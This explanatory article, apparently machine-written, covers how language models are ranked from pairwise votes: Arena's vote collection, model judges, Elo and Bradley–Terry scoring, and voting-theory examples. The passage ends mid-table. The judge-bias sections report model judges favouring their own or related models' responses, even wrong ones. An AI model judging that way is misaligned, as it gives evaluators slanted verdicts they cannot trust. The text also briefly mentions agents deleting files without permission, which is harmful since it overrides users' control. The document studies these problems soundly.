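# Ranking language models from pairwise preferences, and whether the voting rule changes the order

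## From single comparisons to a ranking: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Evaluators often compare models by counting their correct answers on a benchmark with an answer key, such as a set of multiple-choice questions. An open-ended prompt such as "Write a metaphor about time" has no answer key, so evaluators collect *comparisons* instead. In each one, a person or another language model (a *model judge*) sees two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Evaluators then combine many comparisons into a ranking of the models. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) where anyone can compare two anonymous models for free.

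Elections also require turning many people's choices into one order. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, and they know that sensible voting rules can produce different results from the same ballots. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) were early in applying such rules to AI systems. In *Vote'n'Rank*, they used them to rank systems across benchmarks with many tasks. Finding out how much the choice of rule changes the order of real language models requires data.

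### Why evaluators ask for a preference

Prompts without an answer key are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model to sort 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. The newer model classified 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that they allow many good answers, and 8,817 as closed-ended.

Arena's founders describe their platform in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They ask users to pick the better of two responses instead of grading each one, say from 1 to 10, because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Picking the better response needs no shared scale, and nobody has to write down what a good response is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people recognise acceptable output far more easily than they can specify it.

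The meaning of a grade also drifts over time. Arena's users can vote that both responses are bad, which is a kind of grade. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked these votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, though it had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes. A grade from 2023 therefore means something different from one given in 2024, while the meaning of a preference changes much less.

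Preferences vary from person to person. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge the same two responses, the group often split. If 60% of people prefer one response, the other 40% need not be mistaken, and there may be no further fact about which response is better.

### From one vote to a table of margins

On Arena, a user types a prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their responses side by side without names. The user may continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. The public log that Chen and colleagues used has one entry per vote, with the two models, the verdict, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the time, and some facts about the prompt, such as its language. Of roughly 1.8 million votes in their sample, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are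 bad", so about 64% were for one of the two models.

The entries go into a table with one row and one column per model, where each cell holds the share of comparisons that the row model won against the column model. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength, and sorts by strength. Voting rules can work directly from the table, using the *margin*, which is the share of comparisons that one model wins against another minus the share it loses. A model that wins 50%, loses 30% and ties 20% has a margin of +0.2. The *margin matrix* lists this number for every pair. Some papers, including *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), subtract counts of votes instead of shares. Dividing their result by the number of votes gives the margin as defined here.

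A margin of +0.2 does not show whether it comes from ten votes or ten thousand. Chiang and colleagues explain that Arena deliberately sends more votes to pairs of similar strength, where the order is hardest to settle, so some margins in the table are much more reliable than others.

An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns many comparisons or rankings into one ranking, one winner or a set of winners. Two small examples show the problems such a rule must handle.

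Five voters rank three models. Two rank them A, B, C from first to last, and the other three rank them C, A, B. All five put A above B, so A beats B by 5 to 0. C beats both A and B by 3 to 2. Each cell below gives the margin of the row model over the column model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| **B** | −1.0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **C** | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

C is the *Condorcet winner*, a model that beats every other model in a majority of their direct comparisons. But C's victories are narrow, and two in five voters rank it last. Every voter ranks A first or second, and its one victory is unanimous. The choice of aggregation rule determines, explicitly or implicitly, whether the number of opponents beaten counts for more than the size of the victories.

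In the cycle example, A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 80%, with no ties.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| **B** | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| **C** | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

This is a *cycle*, a set of models with no consistent order. There is no Condorcet winner, and any ranking will contradict at least one of the three majorities.

Cycles can arise even when every voter is consistent. If one voter ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by 2 to 1. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to a single language model that states its preferences many times. The model may switch between several orderings that are each consistent but look incoherent when combined.

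No single group of voters with full rankings could produce the exact percentages in the cycle example. Each voter can agree with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", because all three together would form a circle. The shares of voters who agree with each statement can therefore add up to at most 2, a limit that *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* sets out for choice models in general. The five-voter example reaches exactly 2, but the shares in the cycle example add up to 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, use another form of this limit to test whether a model's choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. If the percentages in the cycle example are exact, either the pairs were compared by different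 people or on different prompts, or some judges contradicted themselves.

### Who the voter is

In a ranking of language models, the models are the candidates, but it is less obvious who the voters are than in an ordinary election. Researchers have treated users, tasks, prompts and judges as voters.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a voter. It assumes that each user has a complete ranking of all models in mind and that each vote agrees with that ranking, though the platform sees only a few pairs from it. Someone who prefers one model for code and another for letters does not fit this assumption well, so the paper allows a "user" to stand for a person together with a task.

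Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter. They illustrate this with a pentathlon whose events, including archery and synchronised swimming, use different scoring systems. Each event ranks the contestants by its own scores, so the scores don't have to be converted to a common scale. A single prompt can also be a voter if every model answers it and a judge ranks the responses. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), the voters are model judges, some more reliable than others.

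A majority can be a majority of tasks, comparisons or voters, depending on which is counted equally. If each task gets one vote, a benchmark with ten coding tasks and one poetry task gives coding ten of the eleven votes. If each comparison gets one vote, more active users have more influence. On Arena's pairs of unchanging models, Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes. If each voter had equal weight, that group would have about 1% of the total.

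Whether a cycle appears can depend on whether preferences are examined prompt by prompt or averaged over all prompts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare models' responses to each prompt. For four sets of three models, its preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when the three models were close in strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the figure was above 20% for every set. Yet when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, they found no cycle among 20 models. Combining preferences can therefore remove inconsistencies, as well as create a cycle from the preferences of consistent voters.

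Counting voters and candidates also raises the problem of the *clone*, a model or prompt that behaves the same, or nearly the same, as one already in the data. If prompts vote, a hundred rewordings of one question are like a hundred ballots from one person. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that this redundancy skews any rating that averages over prompts. Models can also resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues measured how similar in meaning responses to the same open-ended prompt were, on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, and two versions of Qwen returned the same motto word for word. This suggests that a long leaderboard has fewer distinct candidates than it lists, although similar responses to single prompts do not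 make any two models clones.

Elections and arena data differ most in what each voter supplies. Voting theory usually assumes that each voter ranks all the candidates. The log that Chen and colleagues analysed holds 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 identifiers on 129 models, an average of fewer than four votes per identifier, while 129 models form 8,256 pairs. Arena therefore holds scattered comparisons from many people and almost no one's full ranking. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, note that it is unclear how well voting methods work when data are missing or uneven in this way. Anyone who applies a voting rule to Arena must either treat the pooled table as if one electorate had produced it, which the cycle example shows can be false, or estimate the missing votes.

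### What counts as a changed ranking

Does the order of the models change if the comparisons stay fixed and the aggregation rule changes? If the rule stays fixed and the prompts, the models or the votes change instead, does the order change by more or by less? Answering both questions requires a measure of how far apart two rankings are.

The usual measure of how much two rankings differ is the *Kendall-tau distance*, the number of pairs they put in opposite order. In the five-voter example, the ballots A, B, C and C, A, B both rank A above B but order the other two pairs differently, so their distance is 2. Dividing by the total number of pairs, *m*(*m* − 1)/2 for *m* models, gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1, here 2/3. Many papers report Kendall's correlation instead. When neither ranking contains ties, it equals one minus twice the normalised distance, so a correlation of 0.9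 means that 5% of the pairs are in opposite order.

The distance treats all positions alike. In a ranking of 100 models, swapping first and second place adds 1 to the distance, and so does swapping the last two. Reversing the ten models from 41st to 50th place adds 45, although this makes no difference to someone who only wants the best model. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) addresses this problem with a version of the distance that gives more weight to the upper ranks.

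A change at the top is therefore a separate finding from the overall distance between two rankings. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn from data tables, works out how quickly two independent benchmarks converge on the same ranking as they grow. Agreement on first place depends on the gap between the best system and the runner-up, while agreement on the whole order depends on the smallest gap anywhere in the list, which is often much narrower. Two benchmarks can therefore agree on the winner long before they agree on the whole order.

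Some changes in the order may be just noise. Arena gives each model a raw rank, its place by score, and a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst place that the models' confidence intervals allow. Suppose that model X's score lies between 1490 and 1510, Y's between 1480 and 1500, and Z's between 1440 and 1460. X and Y could each be first or second, so both have a spread of 1 to 2, while Z can only be third. Arena counts two models as tied when their spreads overlap. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead treats the order of two models as resolved only if the confidence interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. This test can separate two models whose own intervals overlap.

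If a new rule puts Y above X, it has reordered two models whose order was already unclear from the votes. If it puts Z above Y, more votes of the same kind would probably not undo the change, and the change must come from the rule.

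## How people and model judges supply the comparisons

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, as Chiang and colleagues reported. In June 2026 Arena reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million users a month. A private company, Arena Intelligence Inc., now runs the site. AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* dates the company to 2025 and its change of name from LMArena to 2026. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla led a $200 million investment in October 2026 that valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). As Constantin (2026) explains in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Arena earns its revenue by selling detailed analyses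 of model performance to other firms and to AI developers, the kind of company whose models it ranks.

### How Arena turns a prompt into a counted vote

Arena's users write their own prompts. In Battle Mode, the standard mode, they compare two unnamed models. The site draws new models after each vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Users can also pick two models by name and compare them side by side, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking.

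Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from Arena's direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model. Arena converts 10% of these chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these comparisons come with earlier conversation attached, and their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena discards the cases where the user skips the vote, so every remaining comparison has a winner. It found that the votes were biased towards the response on the left and towards models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. To keep these biases out of the scores, Arena now estimates them together with the models' strengths.

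The choice of pairs matters because votes are scarce and the models are close. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, put the typical number of comparisons at tens to hundreds per pair. When they wrote, the first-ranked model won only 58% of its comparisons against the twentieth. The rule that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024 spends votes where they reduce uncertainty most. It draws a pair with a probability proportional to

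√(*v*/*n*) − √(*v*/(*n* + 1)),

where *n* is the number of votes on the pair so far and *v* measures how much those votes vary. The difference is the amount by which one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If the votes on two pairs vary equally, a pair with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up as a pair with 100. Votes vary most when two models are evenly matched, which is why close pairs received more of them.

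Chiang and colleagues tested the pairing rule in a simulation fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairing. The saving was much smaller for the models' overall scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is closer to random pairing. Every publicly available model typically has the same chance of being drawn, with some adjustments, and Arena weights the votes in its scores to offset any imbalance. Developers may also test unreleased models under code names, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised for favouring a handful of companies. At least one model in every comparison must be public, and both must be public in at least 20% of comparisons. A model needs at least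 1,000 votes to enter the ranking. If those votes came in before the model's release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

Arena filters the votes before computing scores. Many users send identical prompts, so for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts Arena keeps only a limited number of votes. This removes about 10% of all votes. Arena also uses a language model to detect conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes.

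Since September 2025 Arena has also removed voters whose patterns are statistically unusual. Chiang and colleagues had earlier published a test for such voters, which compares each of a user's votes with previous votes on the same pair and combines the evidence across votes. They tried it on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. The stricter of two settings flagged 13 users from the first group and 1 ordinary user, while the looser setting flagged 21 and 8. Because the test measures how far a user's votes differ from earlier ones, a careful voter with uncommon tastes could look like someone who clicks at random.

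### Scores for agents without votes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line. Since June 2026 Arena has ranked agents without asking anyone to compare two of them. Each session uses one randomly chosen model, and Arena's first version recorded five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint;
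- whether the agent carried out corrections;
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command;
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist.

Because the model for each session is chosen at random, the gap between a model's average result and the average across models estimates the effect of choosing that model. Arena then averages these effects over the signals.

The definitions of the signals affect the order. At first, the signal for corrections covered only what happened after a user had corrected the agent, so a model could earn credit only after making a mistake, and more mistakes gave it more chances. In September 2026, Arena began counting every turn it could judge. In October it redefined the signal for failed commands, using a language model to decide which failures were the agent's fault, and many models shifted. A further revision in November introduced an Agent Arena Index.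 Arena also published a separate Alignment Index for 27 models in October, which covers failures such as deleting files without permission.

None of these rankings includes pairwise comparisons of responses, so they provide no margin matrix. A voting rule could still use them by treating each signal as a voter, as Lanctot and colleagues do with tasks.

### Benchmarks that replace the voter with a model

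Human votes take days to accumulate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised a faster method, using a language model as the judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question. To compare two responses, GPT-4 receives the question, both responses and instructions to be impartial, to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. It explains its reasoning and then names a winner or declares a tie. GPT-4 can also grade each response separately from 1 to 10, and MT-Bench's best-known scores come from this mode.

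AlpacaEval, which researchers at Stanford released in the same year, compares every model with one fixed opponent, the *baseline*, on 805 instructions. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline. The first baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which GPT-4 beat about 95% of the time, leaving little room to distinguish stronger models. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and its later scores include an adjustment for response length.

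LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, built the Arena-Hard benchmark from prompts written by Arena's users. Some prompts separate models much better than others. Chiang and colleagues had compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. To find demanding prompts, LMSYS grouped Arena's prompts by topic and had language models check each prompt against seven criteria, including creativity and technical accuracy. It then drew 500 prompts from the topics with high average scores.

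Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then picks one of five verdicts, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better. It judges each pair twice, once in each order. Like AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard compares all models with a baseline. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, and it uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

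In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores new models before enough people have voted on them. It uses a *reward model*, trained on millions of Arena votes, to give any response a number that reflects how much people would like it. AutoEval takes real prompts and responses from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. It then converts the difference between the numbers for the new response and the original one into a probability that a person would prefer the new one. The usual calculation treats these probabilities as votes and combines them with the human votes on other models to produce a ranking in under an hour.

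Arena tested AutoEval by using a reward model trained on data through April 2026 to score models that arrived later. The rank correlation between these scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval identified the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart on Arena's scale, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Neither AutoEval nor human votes could separate models within 5 points of each other.

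### How closely judges agree with people

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of comparisons on which a judge and a person pick the same response. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people, slightly more than the 81% between two people. Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. When they included both and counted the changed verdicts as ties, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between two people. Two judges guessing at random would agree half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three, so the lower figures reflect a harder test as well as more disagreement.

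Chiang and colleagues ran a similar check on Arena. They sampled comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13b and with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and asked graduate students to judge the responses again after checking facts online, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The table shows the percentage of comparisons on which each pair of judges agreed.

| | GPT-4-Turbo vs Llama-2-13b | GPT-4-Turbo vs GPT-3.5-Turbo |
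|---|---|---|
| Arena user and expert 1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Arena user and expert 2 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| Arena user and GPT-4 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8 | 79.4 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the crowd's votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than both opponents, which made it easy for users and experts to agree. Against Llama-2-13b, Arena's users chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. Two judges who chose it at those rates without reading the responses would agree on about 75% of comparisons if there were no ties, more than the 72.8% observed. The same calculation gives 67% to 73% for the other three pairings of users with experts, where observed agreement was 5 to 12 points higher. The experts' votes therefore confirm which model was better overall, but they are much weaker evidence of whether users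 picked the better response to a particular prompt.

A ranking does not require agreement on every prompt, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. LMSYS therefore also measured *separability*, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, which was 87% for Arena-Hard and 23% for MT-Bench. High separability is useful only if the judge's errors are random, because a judge that consistently favours one model will also separate it from the others with high confidence.

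### Biases in the judge's verdicts

Couch (2025) notes in *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* that model judges often prefer the response they read first, the longer response, or the response they wrote themselves. If a benchmark shows each model first half the time, the preference for the first response need not favour any model. The other two biases would still favour models that write longer responses and the model acting as judge.

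Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showing each pair of similar responses to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first response. However, similar responses are the hardest case. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges and found that position bias depends strongly on the difference in quality between the responses.

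AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two responses, which balances the judge's position bias over many prompts but leaves it in each verdict. Zheng and colleagues recommend judging both orders and declaring a winner only if the verdicts match. This removes the advantage of going first but cannot recover a preference that the judge never expressed, so a judge that always picks the first response would produce only ties.

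Length bias is harder to isolate, since a longer response may contain more useful information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 responses that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Stronger judges still reward length in ordinary use. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers with those it gave when asked to be concise or detailed. Against the standard answers, the concise ones had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%. Some of this difference may reflect better content, but a single instruction about style should not change a model's win rate so much.

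Research on self-preference faces a similar difficulty, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own responses. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. At that rate, a model whose responses people choose in 40 of 100 comparisons would choose them itself in 68. Comparing judges with people accounts for quality as people see it, and *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) builds the same idea into a statistical model. The study used expert ratings of more than 5,000 responses to estimate quality, then tested whether nine model judges scored their own responses higher than that quality would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Both also favoured other models from their own family, so replacing a judge with another model from its family does not solve the problem. *Beyond the Surface*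 (Chen, Wang and colleagues) likewise subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score a judge gives its own responses.

Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to test self-preference without human ratings. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested judges from seven model families on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, in that their own answers were better. But judges often preferred their own answer even when it was wrong, and this tendency was more pronounced in stronger models, though they made fewer errors. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this harmful self-preference. It is unclear how far these findings apply to open-ended prompts, where the judge cannot check an answer and legitimate self-preference is hard to tell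 from bias.

The cause may be that judges recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 distinguished their own text from that of other models and people better than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, self-preference grew in proportion. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest a simpler explanation. They found that judges overrate text they would have been likely to produce, whether or not they wrote it. This would also explain why judges favour related models, whose text tends to be similar.

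Human voters show biases that resemble the position and family biases of model judges. In its converted direct chats, Arena found that voters favoured the left-hand response and the organisation behind the earlier turns. Arena can estimate these biases because it randomises the models and has a very large number of votes. A benchmark with one judge and a few hundred prompts is less able to do so, which is a reason to use judges from several families.

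### One baseline or every pair

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model only with the baseline, mainly because this requires fewer verdicts. To rank 20 models, including the baseline, on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a judge compares the other 19 with the baseline on each prompt, which takes 15,295 verdicts. A *round-robin*, in which every model is compared with every other, has 190 pairs and takes 152,950 verdicts. Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of verdicts for either method.

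The cheaper design assumes that results against the baseline show how the other models would fare against each other. In the earlier cycle example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each choice of baseline produces a different ranking (the baseline itself counts as winning 50%):

| Baseline | Win rates | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 80%, A 50%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, B 50%, C 30% | A, B, C |
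| C | B 70%, C 50%, A 20% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first once and last once on the same data, depending on which model is the baseline. A round-robin gives A an average win rate of 40% and B and C 55% each. The cycle remains, but the result no longer depends on the choice of baseline.

Comparing models with a baseline can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A beats the baseline in 60%, and B beats the baseline in 70%. The majorities put A first, B second and the baseline last, but the benchmark ranks B above A because B wins more often against the baseline. This can happen if B is particularly good at the prompts on which the baseline is weak.

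This distinction helps explain the results of Xu and colleagues, who studied the problem in AlpacaEval's setting. Although GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences over their 20 models contained no cycle, the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. Having no cycles guarantees only that the majority preferences fit a single order, while a ranking against a baseline also depends on the size of each win rate.

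Xu and colleagues then replaced comparisons against the baseline with a round-robin and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the results. Kendall's correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, the number of pairs in the opposite order from Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The improvement is modest, and some of it may come from having ten times as many verdicts, which would make the ranking more precise even if the judge were perfectly consistent. A bias towards long responses or towards models from the judge's own family would remain, because it affects a model's results against every opponent.

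To reduce the number of pairings, Xu and colleagues adapted the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar results. Their method matches each model with opponents of similar estimated strength and updates the estimates as verdicts arrive. For *m* models, the number of pairings then grows roughly as *m* log *m* instead of *m*². The method also collects verdicts on the pairs where they are most informative, as Arena's 2024 rule did with human votes.

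A judge that grades responses one at a time cannot rank them inconsistently on a single prompt. If response A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. This holds for MT-Bench's grades and for the scores from AutoEval's reward model. Averaging grades over prompts gives each model one number, so no cycle can arise there either. AutoEval instead turns its scores into votes on each prompt, and the combined votes can still form a cycle if the models are strong on different prompts.

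## How Elo and Bradley–Terry turn votes into scores

Chiang and colleagues published Arena's first leaderboard in May 2023, using the Elo rating system from chess. In December 2023 Arena replaced the Elo ratings with scores from a Bradley–Terry model. Both methods use the same formula for the chance that one language model beats another. Elo ratings are adjusted after each vote, while Bradley–Terry scores are chosen to best fit all the votes together.

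### Elo and the order of the votes

If model A has the rating *a* and model B the rating *b*, the Elo formula gives the probability that A wins as

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A model's predicted chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives a 91% chance, or odds of 10 to 1. The first-ranked model that won 58% of its comparisons against the twentieth was therefore only about 56 points ahead of it.

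After each vote, A's rating changes to

*a* + *K*(*s* − *p*),

where *s* is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. An expected win changes little and a surprise changes more. The constant *K* sets the size of the steps. Chess typically uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, according to Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*.

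The same votes in a different order produce different Elo ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, *K* is 32, and each model wins one vote. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. A is now the favourite, so it loses more than 16 points when B wins the second vote, and it finishes at 998.5 against B's 1001.5. If B wins first, A finishes three points ahead.

Recent votes count for more in Elo because each update partly overwrites the earlier ones. With *K* at 16, a vote between two evenly matched models loses half its influence on their gap after about 15 more votes between them. Giving recent votes more weight suits chess players, who improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so an old vote is as informative about it as a new one.

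The fluctuations also continue however many votes come in. For two evenly matched models and a *K* of 16, the update formula makes the rating gap vary with a standard deviation of about 53 points. A model that wins 55% of its comparisons with another should lead it by only 35 points, so a single run will often put the two in the wrong order.

Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 results between two models, then shuffled them and recomputed the Elo ratings from the same starting point. When the better model won about half the time, the ratings from a single ordering were very unstable, and a larger *K* made them less stable. When it won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were much more stable. Averaging over at least 100 orderings produced stable ratings that matched the win rates.

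A very small *K* causes a different problem. In another simulation, A won 75% of its comparisons with B, B won 51% of its comparisons with C, and A never met C. With a mean rating of 1400, the ratings that match these win rates exactly are 1530 for A, 1339 for B and 1332 for C. The averages over 100 orderings were:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratings | 1530 | 1339 | 1332 |
| *K* = 16 | 1526 | 1341 | 1333 |
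| *K* = 1 | 1496 | 1343 | 1361 |

With *K* at 1, C ranked above B. Boubdir and colleagues count this as a failure of transitivity but also suspect that the steps were too small. The comparison with the exact ratings supports that explanation, since A's rating was also still far too low.

Human judgements on 400 prompts showed a similar pattern. Flan-T5-XXL won 64% of its comparisons with the smaller Flan-T5-XL and stayed ahead at every setting. Dolly-v2-7b won only 51% against Dolly-v2-12b, and their ratings were volatile until the researchers averaged over 100 orderings with a fairly small *K*.

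Arena had run into the same problem. In *Blog posts*, bryanyzhu recalls an Arena demonstration in which replaying the matches in reverse order changed the ratings substantially. Arena dealt with this by averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orderings, as Chiang and colleagues explained when they announced the change of method. This stabilised the ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they reflected how much a single run could vary.

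### Bradley–Terry fits all the votes at once

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each contestant a positive strength. If A's strength is *g* and B's is *h*, A beats B with probability

*g*/(*g* + *h*).

If A is three times as strong as B, it wins three comparisons out of four. Taking logarithms of the strengths gives the Elo formula on a different scale. Multiplying the natural logarithms by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Elo points. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

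To fit the model, Arena looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For each vote, let *p* be the probability that the left-hand model wins according to the scores, and let *y* be 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The best scores maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all votes of

*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss (*y* = ½). The order of the votes has no effect because a sum is the same in any order.

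Elo solves the same problem approximately. Lanctot and colleagues show that each Elo update is a small step towards ratings that make the latest vote more probable, and *K* sets the length of the step. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes Elo as the online form and Bradley–Terry as the batch form. Elo has the advantage of needing only the latest result and the two ratings involved, but Arena doesn't need this advantage because it holds the entire history of votes.

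Chiang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry scores and averaged Elo ratings gave almost the same ranking. Bradley–Terry mainly improved the confidence intervals, which became narrower for models with many votes and wider for new models.

The new method assumes that a model's strength stays constant, so Arena stopped pooling votes on different versions of the same product. Scored separately, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 1201 and the June version got 1152. Users might have preferred the March version, but the users and their prompts might also have changed after Arena retired it. Arena brought the March version back to check, and it was still performing strongly after 1,000 new votes.

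### Total wins decide the order

At the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If a model had won more often than its score predicted, raising that score would make the votes more probable, so the scores would not yet be the best fit.

Suppose every pair of models has the same number of comparisons. A model with a higher score than another has a better predicted chance against every common opponent, and a better than even chance in their direct comparisons, so it has more predicted wins in total. Since each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by total wins.

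Borda's voting rule produces the same order. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Each point is one pairwise win, so a candidate's Borda count is its total number of wins. If ties count as half-wins, adding up each row of the margin matrix also gives this order.

In the earlier five-voter example, each pair has five comparisons. A beats B five times and C twice, for 7 wins. C beats A and B three times each, for 6 wins, and B beats C twice, for 2 wins. A comes first, although C is the Condorcet winner. Lanctot and colleagues use this example to show that Elo can rank another model above a Condorcet winner.

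Solving for the scores puts A about 53 points above C and 269 above B. The fitted win rates differ from the observed ones for every pair:

| | Observed | Bradley–Terry |
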